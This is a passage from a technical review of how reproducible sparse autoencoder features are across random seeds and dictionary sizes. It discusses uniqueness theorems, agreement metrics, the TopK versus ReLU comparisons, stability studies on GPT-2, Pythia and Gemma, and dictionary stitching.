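The most visible problem is that the experiments used far fewer examples than the theorem's set contains. Song and colleagues' smallest artificial experiment has F = 16 and k = 3. There are 560 ways to choose three columns out of 16, so the theorem's set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, and the experiment used 50,000. They trained their SAEs on Pythia with F = 16,384 and 5 × 10⁸ tokens. At that dictionary size, even k = 2 would require about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ examples, and the best of these SAEs used k = 20, which raises the number to about 10¹³³.

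This gap is less serious than it looks for the artificial data, because Hillar and Sommer also prove versions of the theorem for randomly drawn examples, which need far fewer. It is enough to have k + 1 random examples for each choice of columns, which makes (k + 1) · C(F, k) in total, or 2,240 for F = 16 and k = 3. If the choice of columns is also random, 50,000 examples are enough with a probability of about 95%. Hillar and Sommer use amounts drawn from a uniform distribution in their proof, while Song and colleagues drew them from a bell curve, but this should make no difference. For Pythia, even the smaller bound is about 10⁶⁷.

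The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs on language models do not achieve. For example, the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with k = 64 left about 11% of the variation in the activations unexplained. And the theorem assumes that the activations are sparse sums of F directions, which is what researchers use SAEs to investigate.

The spark condition is easier to meet. Randomly chosen directions satisfy it almost surely as long as 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions, and with k = 20 that means only 40 columns at a time in 768 dimensions. Song and colleagues propose checking it on a trained SAE with a test they call the round trip, which decodes a k-sparse list into an activation, encodes that activation again, and compares the result with the original list. They prove that an SAE that passes for every k-sparse list meets the spark condition,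 because if two lists gave the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them and the other would fail the test.

When k is at least 2, no SAE with more latents than dimensions can pass exactly. If two latents are active together, the encoder has to return the first one's activation unchanged, however strong the second is, so the first latent's encoder row must be perpendicular to the second's decoder column. This must hold for every pair of latents, which would make all F decoder columns linearly independent, but a space of d dimensions can contain at most d linearly independent columns. An SAE can pass approximately, which is all Song and colleagues require in practice, but Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness result is about exact sums.

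The theorem's premises are sufficient to ensure that only one dictionary fits, but if they fail, runs may either agree or disagree. Paulo and Belrose's low overlap therefore does not contradict the theorem, and a high score on Pythia does not follow from it. Song and colleagues likewise describe their scores on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency rather than a guarantee.

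Even if all its premises held, the theorem would establish only that a single dictionary fits, and training might still stop at one that doesn't. TopK guarantees in advance that at most k latents are active, but any SAE that stayed within that limit and reproduced the examples exactly would have the right dictionary, even if it used ReLU.

### Artificial data with known features

Song and colleagues used artificial data, where the true features are known, to test whether runs that agree with each other also find the right features. They drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions as the true dictionary and made each activation by adding three of them in random amounts. They trained SAEs with 16 latents from five seeds and measured agreement between runs with PW-MCC. To measure recovery, they used the same calculation to compare a run with the true dictionary instead of with another run.

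The TopK SAEs, which had the correct k of 3, reached a recovery of 0.97. ReLU SAEs rose to 0.72 during training and then fell back to 0.63. In both cases, agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery and ended close to the same value as recovery. This match is Song and colleagues' main argument for using PW-MCC on language models, where nobody knows the true features.

The ReLU SAEs' score of 0.63 is barely better than random, because eight dimensions leave little room for directions to differ. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions would average about 0.6 after one-to-one matching. (The formula for chance similarity in the first section is too crude for so few dimensions and gives an even higher value.) The TopK SAEs, by contrast, recovered nearly everything.

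Both the dictionary size and k were correct in this experiment. A researcher working on a language model could not ensure that, so Song and colleagues also tried dictionaries of the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. The SAEs had learned several near-copies of the same feature, and different runs had different copies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since recovery needs a good match for only 80 of the 160 latents, while PW-MCC includes all of them. Still, two runs can disagree even when each contains all the right features, so a low PW-MCC does not prove that a run has missed any.

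When the SAE had 80 latents for 800 features, and so had room for at most a tenth of them, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Song and colleagues used 20 dimensions in closely related runs. If they did so here too, random directions would score about two thirds on recovery and about a half on agreement, so neither result would be far above chance.

Another experiment varied k while the true number of active features stayed at eight. Recovery peaked at k = 8 and fell more steeply below that value than above it, so Song and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure to choose a k that is too high rather than too low. The theorem cannot explain this peak because the spark condition fails at k = 8. The activations had only eight dimensions, so any eight independent directions could rebuild any activation exactly. On language models, Paulo and Belrose found that raising k lowers agreement,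 as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

Real features also differ greatly in how often they occur. To imitate this, Song and colleagues grouped the 800 features into ten clusters, some of which occurred far more often than others. A cluster that occurred twice as often as another got about 2.5 times as many of the SAE's latents, which is more than its proportional share. A dictionary can therefore be too large for common features, which may be recovered as varying near-copies, and at the same time too small for rare ones, which may not be recovered at all.

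### Agreement on Pythia and Gemma

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia 160M, each with 16,384 latents and three seeds. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and two seeds. The table shows the PW-MCC of five types. One of them, the Gated SAE, computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
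|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The two remaining types scored between 0.57 and 0.63. Random dictionaries would score only about 0.16 on Pythia and less on Gemma, so these scores are well above chance. But JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 to 0.74, which suggests that the table does not give a fixed ranking of designs.

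These are also best-case figures. Song and colleagues tried six settings for each type and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia that was k = 20, the lowest value tried, and for ReLU it was the strongest penalty tried, so both types might have scored higher with a lower k or a stronger penalty. More importantly, the table compares SAEs that may differ in sparsity and reconstruction. It supports the claim that a PW-MCC of 0.8 is attainable, but researchers can't use it to predict the score of an SAE tuned for another goal.

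Song and colleagues report no strong trade-off between reconstruction and agreement, but Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 show one. When they raised k in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of latents that almost never recurred more than doubled. A researcher who picks k for the highest agreement will usually get less accurate reconstruction.

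The average also doesn't show differences within a dictionary. Song and colleagues sorted the matched latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia by how often each latent was active.

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

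The average rises from 0.514 in the lowest-frequency group to 0.964 in the highest, but those two groups hold only 1% of the pairs. Across the other 99%, the averages range from 0.742 to 0.888. Song and colleagues also grouped each pair by the lower of its two frequencies, which probably exaggerates the trend. Two unrelated latents often differ widely in frequency, so badly matched pairs tend to fall into the lower groups. Paulo and Belrose, who used the frequency in only one SAE, found a less regular pattern.

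Song and colleagues point out that the less consistent features may include rare ones, such as those for minority groups or languages with little training text, and that researchers who trust only consistent features could overlook them.

Song and colleagues also tested whether similar directions have similar meanings. GPT-4.1 described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then rated how alike the two descriptions in each matched pair were, from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues averaged the ratings of 20 pairs from each range of directional similarity.

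| Cosine similarity | Matched pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 to 0.113 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.113 to 0.195 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.195 to 0.336 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.336 to 0.580 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.580 to 1.000 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

In one pair from the top range, both descriptions mentioned the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags. In a pair from the bottom range, the first latent responded to mathematical markup and the second to the start of code blocks. The range just below the top is more mixed and includes two latents for the word "yellow", whose descriptions GPT-4.1 rated 9 out of 10. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, this feature would count as missing from the other run, although both runs had a latent for it.

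The ratings show that PW-MCC reflects more than geometric similarity. But descriptions based on the ten strongest passages give little information about weaker activations, so two latents with the same description may still be active on different inputs. Song and colleagues add that a dictionary can be highly consistent and still misrepresent what the model does, and that researchers need to test for this separately.

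### Does TopK or ReLU repeat better?

Song and colleagues found TopK far more repeatable than ReLU. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, where both ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK. This disagreement matters to laboratories choosing an architecture for repeatability.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs on GPT-2 and found a clear advantage for ReLU. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream and looked for each latent's nearest neighbour in the other runs, using the usual threshold of 0.7. They call a latent unstable if it has a counterpart in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it has one in at least 95%.

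| SAE type | Active latents (L0) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.003 | 0.810 |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.006 | 0.764 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 0.053 | 0.619 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 0.098 | 0.522 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 0.118 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 0.038 | 0.602 |

At about the same sparsity, ReLU has an unstable share of 0.003 and TopK has one of 0.098, but ReLU also explains less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). In the second and third rows, where the two types explain nearly the same variance, ReLU still has far fewer unstable latents, although it needs almost three times as many active ones. This suggests that ReLU's stability is not due only to weaker reconstruction. JumpReLU matches the reconstruction of the best TopK SAE with about a third of its unstable share.

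The source of randomness cannot explain why Song and colleagues got the opposite result from Paulo and Belrose. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) lists what recent stability studies varied between runs. It reports that both teams, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed the initial weights and kept the order of the data fixed.

Site and width also cannot explain why Song and colleagues disagree with Gerasimov and colleagues, because both trained on the residual stream and used 16,384 latents on 768-dimensional activations. The language model does differ, since Paulo and Belrose's comparison and Gerasimov and colleagues' both used GPT-2, but *Beyond SAEs* also put ReLU slightly ahead on Pythia 160M. Width probably does help explain why Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs on Pythia, which had twice as many latents, agreed less than Song and colleagues' did.

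An average similarity and the share of latents above a threshold can rank two dictionaries differently. With a threshold of 0.7, if every latent has a similarity of 0.75, the average is 0.75 and all the latents pass. If 60% have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.6, the average is higher, at 0.81, but only 60% pass. This effect is too small to reconcile the two studies, though. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser ReLU SAE, 81% of latents reached a similarity of 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. That alone would put its average at 0.54 or more, above the 0.47 that Song and colleagues measured, so their ReLU SAEs must have been less repeatable.

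Dead latents are the best remaining candidate explanation. A latent that is never active receives little or no training signal, so its direction stays close to its random starting value and matches nothing in another run. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones. Song and colleagues observed more dead latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK and Gated ones, and the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also agreed less across runs. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose suggested dead latents as a partial explanation when discussing the conflict.

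Dead latents may account for only part of the gap between the ReLU SAE's average of 0.47 and the TopK SAE's 0.82. If dead latents match at the chance level of 0.16 and the live latents of the ReLU SAE agree as well as those of the TopK SAE, just over half of the ReLU latents would have to be dead to explain the whole gap, which is a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs must have had hardly any dead latents, unless the count excluded them, because a dead latent would almost always be unstable and only 0.3% to 0.6% of latents were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, which Song and colleagues did not.

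The choice of settings probably contributed too. TopK becomes more repeatable as k falls, and Song and colleagues measured it at k = 20, lower than any value in Gerasimov and colleagues' table. But Song and colleagues also trained on half as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues. This would have put TopK at a disadvantage, since Ghosh and colleagues found that ReLU features settle earlier.

On balance, the evidence favours ReLU SAEs for repeatability when few of their latents are dead, although their reconstruction is noticeably worse. Song and colleagues' result is still useful to anyone whose ReLU SAEs have many dead latents, since a published dictionary includes the dead latents too. Recomputing PW-MCC over live latents only and comparing SAE types at the same L0 would help narrow the dispute, and both would be easy to do with existing SAEs.

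## Gerasimov and colleagues: 96 runs on GPT-2

In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues reported on 96 SAEs trained on the same activations, enough to estimate how often each latent recurs across seeds. Researchers who want to cite a particular latent need this rate, because an average over the whole dictionary doesn't show whether that latent would reappear with another seed, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate. The study also examined what the unreliable latents respond to, how much they matter in GPT-2, and what other runs learn in their place.

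### A recurrence rate for each latent

Each of the 96 runs trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on GPT-2's layer 7 activations, using a billion tokens of web text. Only the starting weights differed between runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as an anchor and searched for each of its latents in the other 95, again by nearest neighbour with a threshold of 0.7. A latent's reappearance probability is the chance of finding a match in a new run, which they estimate as

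p̂ = (number of runs with a match) / 95

Stable latents (p̂ ≥ 0.95) have a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable latents (p̂ ≤ 0.05) have a match in at most four.

About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% must have averaged roughly 0.6. Latents varied widely in how reliably they recurred, as they did in Paulo and Belrose's nine runs.

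The mean is also the expected share of one run's latents that appear in another, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Part of the difference probably comes from Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also requires the encoders to match. They also used a different model and twice as many latents. One-to-one matching doesn't explain the difference, because the set of matched latents hardly changed when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it.

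The shares vary a good deal with the model and the layer. Each cell below gives the unstable share, then the stable share.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9%, 33.9% | 8.8%, 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0%, 44.7% | 5.1%, 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1%, 48.4% | 4.0%, 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2%, 51.3% | 46.8%, 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5%, 68.1% | 2.0%, 50.9% |

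The figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents differ from the 10% and 52% of the main experiment, so the shares are accurate only to within several percentage points. The unstable group is tiny on Gemma. Larger dictionaries don't consistently have more unstable latents, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with size. Nearest-neighbour matching may make the larger dictionaries look more stable than they are, because each latent has more candidates to match. The jump to 46.8% on Pythia has no obvious cause, although many dead latents would produce such a jump.

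### What unstable latents respond to

With 64 of 16,384 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.39% of tokens. Stable latents averaged 0.44% and unstable ones 0.18%.

A rarer latent would contribute less to the reconstruction even if it mattered just as much whenever it was active. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four randomly chosen unstable latents for every stable one. At the average frequencies, this removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones, though unstable latents also tend to be active less strongly. Removing the unstable latents still lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. When they put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2, its next-token predictions also worsened much more with the stable latents removed.

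This is good evidence that the typical unstable latent matters little. But the test averages over random selections of latents and over all tokens, so it could miss a few unstable latents that matter a lot on rare inputs.

The two groups of latents also have different kinds of description. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B describe the latents and then test each description on new passages. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents. The next table shows how many of the descriptions that scored above 0.7 contained a given word.

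| Word in the description | Unstable | Found in 5–10% of runs | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often respond to how words are used, as in "no longer" and similar negations. The change is abrupt, since latents found in 5% to 10% of runs already have far more descriptions containing "phrase" than unstable latents do.

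More than a thousand unstable latents passed the 0.7 cut-off, which supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that a latent can be easy to describe and still fail to recur. Their Supreme Court latent also fits this pattern, since it responds to an abbreviation in one narrow setting.

A language model can detect the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 100 feature descriptions labelled 0 or 1, without saying what the labels meant, and asked it to label another 100. In each set, half the descriptions were of stable features and half were of unstable ones. GPT-5 labelled 88% correctly. With 100 test cases, its true accuracy could be from about 80% to 93%.

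Classifying latents in a real dictionary is harder, because stable ones are about five times as common as unstable ones. If GPT-5 were 88% accurate on both groups, about 42% of the latents it labeled unstable would be stable, even leaving aside the large middle group. Descriptions therefore can't replace retraining. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead predicts stability from six statistics. Researchers can then apply a classifier fitted on one model to larger models or to another family, without dozens of new runs for each. The classifier has to predict stability better than activation frequency alone does.

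### Ten billion tokens

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents just need more training by repeating the experiment with between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off, from about 10% at one billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly, so longer training mostly helped latents in the middle group.

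A core of latents remains unstable long after most of the improvement is over, which narrows the question Paulo and Belrose left open after training on 8 billion tokens. One would expect this if several different dictionaries reach nearly the same loss. However, the 8% figure applies to TopK SAEs with k = 64, not to GPT-2 in general, since ReLU SAEs on the same layer had almost no unstable latents after a billion tokens.

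### The same region, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that when an unstable latent is missing from another run, that run covers the same part of activation space with different directions, rather than having nothing in its place. Ghosh and colleagues credit them with reconciling the earlier findings that different seeds produce different features and that those features span similar spaces.

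Their first measurement is the effective rank of each group's decoder columns, which is roughly the number of dimensions the columns spread across. A matrix's singular values measure how far its columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each singular value by their total to get shares s₁, s₂ and so on. The effective rank is then

ER = exp(−Σ sⱼ ln sⱼ)

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. For equally large samples of latents, the unstable group had an effective rank of about 500, or 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable group had one of about 620, or 81%.

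Next, they tested whether the unstable columns in different runs use the same dimensions. They took the r main directions of one run's unstable columns and measured what share of the squared length of another run's unstable columns lay along them. That share was close to the share along the other run's own r main directions.

This result alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 500 dimensions are most of the space. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 65% of a direction's squared length. The dictionaries were also all fitted to the same activations, so their main directions could agree for reasons unrelated to instability.

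Gerasimov and colleagues got better evidence by training a logistic regression to pick out unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, then applying it to a different run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of unstable latents it found, levelled off between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the cut-off for "unstable". The classifier did about as well on the new run as on the one it was trained on. If a tenth of the latents are unstable, calling every latent unstable scores only 0.18. Unstable latents therefore lie in a distinctive region that is much the same in every run.

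Runs could easily share such a region even if their unstable latents were completely different. By the first section's formula for chance similarity, 1,600 directions drawn at random from 500 dimensions would have a best match of only about 0.17 with a new direction from the same space. If every run drew its unstable latents at random from the shared region, almost none would reach 0.7. The region is also of little use as a vocabulary entry, because two laboratories could agree on it exactly without agreeing on anything specific that a sentence contains.

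### Latents on a circle

Two runs can learn the same subspace without sharing any latents in it. Suppose a network represents some property as points spread evenly around a circle. Three latents, at 0°, 120° and 240°, can rebuild every point exactly, because each point is a sum of non-negative multiples of its two nearest latents.

A second run might put its latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Its reconstruction is just as good and, on average, just as sparse, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either set. But each latent is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, and the usual threshold rejects all three. Yet the direction at 60° is exactly the sum of the first run's directions at 0° and 120°:

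(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866)

With n evenly spaced latents, the worst possible rotation puts each one halfway between two counterparts, and the similarity is cos(180°/n).

| Latents on the circle | Lowest possible similarity to the nearest match |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.97 |

With four or more latents, every latent passes the threshold whatever the rotation, but latents that match can still need different labels. Suppose the circle represents the time of day, and each of five latents is active for the 4.8 hours nearest to it. One run has a latent centred on noon, active from 9:36 to 14:24. In the other run, after the worst rotation, the nearest latents are centred on 9:36 and 14:24, and each shares only half of those hours. Each has a similarity of 0.81 to the noon latent, high enough to count as the same feature, although a label such as "around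 midday" would fit only the noon latent.

The threshold can thus reject latents that belong to a shared structure and accept latents that mean different things, and no single value prevents both errors. Gerasimov and colleagues list the choice of threshold as a limitation. When they varied it, the sizes of the stable and unstable groups changed but the order of the SAE types did not. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting agreement between activations on held-out text alongside decoder similarity, which would reveal the mismatch in the time-of-day example.

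The example depends on the points being evenly spread. If they were bunched at three places, the best dictionary would have a latent at each, and training would push every run toward that dictionary. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out more generally that an SAE's only exact symmetries are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive amounts, so any freedom to rotate latents within a subspace is approximate.

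Circles also have too few dimensions to explain the unstable group. If the three latents take a random rotation in each run, each has a match whenever its nearest counterpart is within about 46°. This gives a reappearance probability of 0.76, well inside the middle group. In more dimensions a match is less likely. An SAE needs at least one more latent than there are dimensions to cover a subspace, because its activations can't be negative. If it uses that minimum, and the latents are evenly arranged and randomly rotated, the probability doesn't fall to 0.05 until the subspace has about twelve dimensions. So if free rotation makes latents unstable, it must happen in subspaces with many more dimensions than a plane.

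### A synthetic test

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, a shared subspace of rank 2. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Different runs still learned subspaces for these features that were more similar than chance would predict. The same difference between the two groups of features appeared when the researchers changed the rank of the shared subspace and the number of active features.

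A match probability of 0.25 is surprisingly low, because a single latent pointing in a random direction in the plane would achieve it. Four or more latents spread evenly around the plane would always include a match. So the SAEs probably have few latents in the plane, have latents bunched together there, or learned latents that mix the plane with other directions. Rotation within a clean shared plane can't fully explain the result, even here.

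Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features. They took activations on which the SAE used just one unstable latent, added that latent's direction back to the reconstruction error, and sorted the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. The method requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, and adding the new directions to the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction. Still, the runs disagreed here even though a true list of features existed and part of the information needed to find it was available.

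Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their synthetic model establishes a sufficient mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model comes from it. Their descriptions of the latents suggest another explanation. One unstable latent responds to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", so it looks more like a bundle of unrelated word fragments than an axis of a shared subspace. If a dictionary is too small for every rare fragment to have its own latent, some fragments must share one, and the groupings may differ between runs. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% when the dictionary became four times as large, which fits this explanation, but layer 10 had no such fall. Bundling and rotation could both contribute, and following the same word fragments across many runs could help separate their effects.

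### Concepts with a curved shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, which arranges the days of the week in a cycle and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They call such shapes manifolds, though they admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The shapes appear to affect the model's predictions, which changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens.

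An SAE can either capture a manifold or tile it. To capture it, the SAE uses one small group of latents that span the surrounding subspace and are active together, like the three latents that span the circle's plane. To tile it, the SAE uses latents that each cover one stretch of the manifold. Tiling is called shattering when the latents hardly overlap, and dilution when there are many redundant, overlapping latents.

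Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama and counted how many latents were needed to reconstruct each manifold. The number was well above the dimension of the space around the manifold, which they classify as dilution. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that were active on years with the same last digit and others that were active on years in the same decade.

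Bhalla and colleagues argue that this naturally leads to instability, because several sets of latents can describe the same manifold equally well and different starting weights produce different sets. Their main experiments compare SAE types and sparsity levels rather than seeds, so this is an inference from the geometry. It also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results only loosely, because the unstable latents on GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling rather than to concepts such as days, colours and years. Many latents tiling a manifold would also tend to pass the 0.7 threshold, as the five latents on the circle do. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, some of the disagreement between runs may be hidden among latents that count as stable.

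They also found that decoder similarity was a poor guide to which latents belonged to the same manifold. Latents that span a subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. Co-activation, meaning which latents are active together, was a much better guide. A search for structure that recurs across seeds should therefore compare activation patterns as well as decoder directions.

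### A network that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They call this the dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Many latents in these SAEs still received descriptions with high detection scores. But the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable latents dominated across a wide range of similarity thresholds.

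The high scores agree with what Heap and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance. On the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the scores overlapped with those for the trained version. A random network still turns the same token into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token and a language model can describe it. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, the scores fell nearly to chance.

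However, latents from random networks were usually active on one or a few distinct tokens, even in late layers, whereas those from the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Simple token latents fail to recur in a random GPT-2. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each of these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so a run can't give every token its own latent. This is the bundling problem again, and it would explain why unstable latents in the trained model look so much like the latents of a random one.

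The ICML 2026 version of the paper recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The control supports its use as a null check, since stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one and detection scores do not. Stability is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a recurring latent may still be a product of the loss, and an unstable one can belong to real structure that each run divides differently. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from recurring latents and trained it a little further, some of its latents shifted towards directions that recur less often, so those directions are evidently useful for reconstruction.

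## Leask and colleagues: dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers can reduce the effect of the random seed by training many autoencoders with different seeds and keeping the latents that recur. That doesn't work as well for dictionary size, because a larger dictionary often replaces the latents of a smaller one with latents that mean something different.

### Base64 and the chemical elements

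In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, one active mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

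The narrower latents also had different effects on the transformer's predictions. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, merges neighbouring digits, so one digit token in base64 never directly follows another. The digit latent therefore raised the probability of a digit coming next much less than the letter latent did.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary covers the same features less specifically. If so, dictionary size would matter fairly little, and a small dictionary would be a usable summary of a large one. But they also noticed that latents merge as well as split. Because a latent in the larger dictionary can descend from several in the smaller one, the latents don't form a tree in which each one only divides into more specific ones.

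Larger dictionaries can also contain latents for things that smaller ones leave out. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. According to Leask and colleagues, one of the larger dictionaries had latents for certain chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Templeton and colleagues also report that the rarity of a concept is systematically related to the size of dictionary needed to give it a latent. (The real differences in size were smaller than the nominal ones. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, against 2% in the smallest, which leaves roughly 12 million live latents and 1 million.)

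A small dictionary is coarse but complete if larger ones only split its features, and incomplete if they also add new features. Somebody who looks through two dictionaries can find examples of both splitting and new features, but can't tell how common each is.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to measure this. They move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction gets better or worse. They applied it to their eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, whose sizes double at each step from 768 to 98,304.

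A stitched SAE uses a set S of latents from the smaller SAE and a set T from the larger one. Its reconstruction is

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ (over S) + Σ z′ⱼd′ⱼ (over T)

where d and d′ are decoder directions, z and z′ are activations, and c is a weighted average of the two SAEs' biases. Each latent keeps its own encoder row, so it is active on exactly the same inputs as before. The biases hardly affect the result, because those of the eight SAEs are nearly identical.

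Suppose an activation extends 5 units along some direction, and both SAEs have a latent that reconstructs this component exactly. Adding the larger SAE's latent to the smaller SAE gives 10 units instead of 5, and the squared error rises from 0 to 25. If the smaller SAE has no latent for that direction, adding the larger SAE's latent lowers the error from 25 to 0. The change in error therefore indicates whether a latent adds new information or repeats what the smaller SAE already has.

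Leask and colleagues added the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary one at a time. Latents whose nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the reconstruction error, and those above 0.7 tended to raise it. They call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents.

The researchers then turned the smaller SAE into the larger one in two stages. They first added the novel latents one by one, which lowered the error and raised L0, the average number of latents active on each input. Next they replaced the overlapping latents in groups, which they formed by linking latents across the two dictionaries whenever their similarity was above 0.7. For example, if a broad latent for sport were linked to narrower ones for football and tennis, those two would replace it. This stage usually lowered L0, because the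 larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents.

Leask and colleagues repeated the two stages at each doubling up to 12,288 latents. They report both that swaps lowered the error on average and that swaps generally raised it. Both could be true if a few large improvements outweighed many small losses, which the plot of individual swaps might not show because it leaves out the outliers. The swaps from 768 to 1,536 must have lowered the error overall, because the process ends with the larger SAE, and adding the novel latents doesn't fully explain that SAE's lower error.

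### Gaps in the smaller dictionaries

Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel. The seed alone can't account for so many, since only 6% of latents lacked a counterpart when Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size. The other 879 latents outnumber those in the smaller dictionary, so some of them must share a nearest neighbour there. Doubling the dictionary produced both new latents and several versions of old ones.

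One of the novel latents is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29, against 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises, but only from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern on average across all 657 novel latents, with the smaller SAE having larger errors on inputs where it seems to lack a feature.

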